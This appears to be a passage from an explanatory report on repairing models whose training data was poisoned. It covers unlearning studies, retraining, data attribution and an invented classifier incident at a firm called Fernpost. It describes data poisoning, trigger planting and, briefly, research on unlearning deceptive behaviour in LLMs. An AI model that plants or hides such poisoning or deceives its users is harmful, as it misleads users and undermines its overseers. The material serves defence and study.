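Unlearning methods change a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data without retraining it from scratch. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that people use "unlearning" for two different aims. One is to remove the effect of particular documents, which they call untraining, and the other is to remove a whole behaviour that the documents represent. If Fernpost finds 50 pages making a false claim and another 500 remain in the corpus, perfect untraining on the 50 would not repair the model, because it would still have learned from the other 500.

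The evidence that unlearning removes poisoning is mixed. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, using an image classifier and GPT-2, a small, old language model. They gave the methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method worked against all the attacks.

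Some methods did well against particular attacks. After poisoning cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining. The same method usually failed against attacks on specific images. That is discouraging for Fernpost, because a campaign about a referendum is closer to a targeted attack than to general sabotage.

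*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports better results with newer models fine-tuned to summarise text. Some of the poisoned summaries changed a name or a number. The researchers used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the model less likely to produce the bad examples. This removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases, compared with 100% for retraining. They describe their method as four to six times more efficient than retraining, but in their direct comparison it took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. Saving four minutes is a poor reason to accept the weaker repair at that scale, though the saving should be larger for bigger models.

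Unlearning can also cause new faults. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine methods and found that models often made things up or answered inconsistently afterwards. The removed behaviour can also return. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which studied a different fault, deception by the model itself, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could reverse the repair. Fernpost would have to test for the old falsehood after every later round of fine-tuning.

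### Whether only full retraining works

Deleting the bad documents and training a new model is the most reliable repair if the team has found nearly all of them. Otherwise, the new model can learn the same falsehood from the documents the team missed.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. Manipulated images made up only 1% of the training data, but even retraining without 80% of them did not remove the harm. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parts of a model most closely tied to the known bad examples, removed a trigger when the researchers had identified just 10% of the manipulated images. But it failed completely when the manipulation consisted of swapped labels, the case most like false reports on Fernpost. It also lowered the classifier's general accuracy.

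Language models may tolerate a different amount of leftover bad data, but the amount a cleanup can leave behind is worrying. If Fernpost's corpus contained 4,000 planted comments and the team found 80% of them, 800 would remain. That is more than three times the number that was enough to plant a trigger, though planting a false claim probably takes more comments.

Retraining is also much cheaper for some faults than for others. If the fault is in the labels, Fernpost only has to fine-tune the classifier again on 40,000 examples. If it is in the base model, the team may have to repeat a training run that costs millions of dollars. Starting from a version saved partway through training costs less, but works only if that version had not yet learned from the bad text.

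Returning to an earlier released model takes minutes, provided the team kept one that predates the contamination. The older model will lack information about recent events and won't detect the newest false stories. Fernpost can limit that loss by using the older model only for the affected topic.

Screening outputs is quick too. A reviewer can check posts on a sensitive topic, or software can compare answers with a database, as Alber and colleagues proposed for medicine. The assistant can also receive checked facts with each question. In the bushfire study, this removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers that Tian and Rizoiu tested, though three still gave a wrong number. The falsehood may remain in the model, so this protection works only while the model receives the right facts.

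Measures short of full retraining can help. Returning to an older model or supplying the current one with facts can protect users the same day, and correct labels may be enough to repair a classifier. But for a falsehood in the base model, no method that needs less computation has yet proved as dependable as retraining on a properly cleaned corpus.

### Finding the documents behind a fault

To clean the corpus or the labels, the team has to know which documents the model learned the falsehood from. The fastest tool is text search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a model's answer and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data. The system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the text in advance, like the entries in a book's index. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages,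 retrieves up to ten documents for each, and usually gives the web address of the original page.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as proof. Like other word matching, the search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace performed poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens when tracing code whose variable names had changed. A classifier's verdict contains no passage to search for, so Fernpost has to search for the text of the misjudged post.

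Data attribution tries to estimate directly which training documents caused a wrong answer. Training on a document shifts the model's parameters slightly, and many attribution methods estimate whether that shift made the wrong answer more likely. They can find a document even if its wording differs from the answer's. Thota and Nilizadeh used attribution scores to find poisoned summaries. In most of their models, the highest-scoring fifth of the examples contained about three-quarters or more of those with false facts. Software then checked whether each high-scoring summary agreed with its source.

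The cost depends on the method and the amount of data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ranked 378,341 fine-tuning examples for $30 with a method based on the model's internal activity and for $320 with one based on parameter changes. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of items, ranking Fernpost's billion pages would take about $80,000 or $850,000, and possibly more because web pages are often longer than fine-tuning examples. Finding a few thousand candidates by text search and ranking only those would be more sensible.

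The ranking still needs checking. The proper test is to retrain the model without the suspected documents, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this is too expensive for large models. The paper instead checks attribution methods on models that were taught invented facts, where the responsible documents are known. *DataDignity* (2026) treats a highly ranked document as evidence for a person to inspect, not as proof of cause. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method can give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the accusation they want to make.

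All of this depends on Fernpost's provenance records and on a stored copy of the text in the form used for training. For labels based on user reports, the team needs to know which accounts sent the reports. Attribution methods that use parameter changes also require the model's weights, and a retraining test requires a version of the model saved before it was trained on the suspected data.

### An incident at Fernpost

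Bursztein advises teams to write and rehearse an incident procedure before they need it. Staff should know whom to call and be able to delay or halt automated decisions while they investigate. In this invented case, a Fernpost reviewer checking random posts finds that classifier 5.1 passed three that make claim B about the referendum, the falsehood that the assistant repeated even with search off.

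In the first hour, the team saves the posts, their scores and the version number, and a second reviewer confirms that the claim is false. The team then tests the classifier on 200 checked posts that make the claim and 200 true posts about the referendum. It catches 30% of the false posts. Classifier 5.0 does little better, because it uses the same base model. Classifier 4.3, built on the previous base model, catches 88% and rarely flags the true posts.

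That afternoon, Fernpost sends all referendum posts to classifier 4.3 and leaves everything else with 5.1. It gives the assistant a short set of checked facts about the referendum. It also stops every training run that uses referendum labels or verdicts from 5.1, so the error can't spread to another model.

Over the next few days, the team searches the labels and the corpus. It finds 120 training posts that make claim B, 70 of them labelled "acceptable", mostly because of reports from one group of accounts. It also finds 1,500 pages in the pretraining corpus that assert the claim. Either could explain the fault, so the team corrects the labels and fine-tunes classifiers on both base models, with the old labels and the corrected ones. It then compares their recall on the 200 false posts:

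| | Old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 4 | 52% | 91% |
| Base model 5 | 30% | 82% |

The labels did most of the damage. Correcting them raises recall by 52 points on base model 5, while going back to base model 4 without correcting them raises it by only 22. But even with corrected labels, base model 5 does nine points worse, so the pages in its corpus probably contributed. (Base model 4 may differ in other ways too.)

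Fernpost's gate requires 85% recall on this claim. The reviewers label 300 more posts about the referendum, true and false, and the team retrains the classifier. Recall reaches 88% on new posts not used in training, and the classifier still allows the true ones. It also has to pass the full reference test set, in case the repair damaged something else. Fernpost runs it for a week without acting on its decisions, then applies them for 5% of users, and then for everyone.

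Classifier 5.1 was in use for 30 days before the reviewer noticed the fault. With 40 posts a day making the claim, it missed about 840 posts, compared with 120 if its recall had been 90%. The team runs the new classifier over the month's posts, sends the changed verdicts to reviewers and tells the affected users about any corrections. The team then adds half of the checked posts to the reference test set and keeps the other half sealed for the next base model.

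That model will train on a corpus without the 1,500 pages. The team still has to test it on claim B before building either tool on it, because the search may have missed paraphrases and translations.
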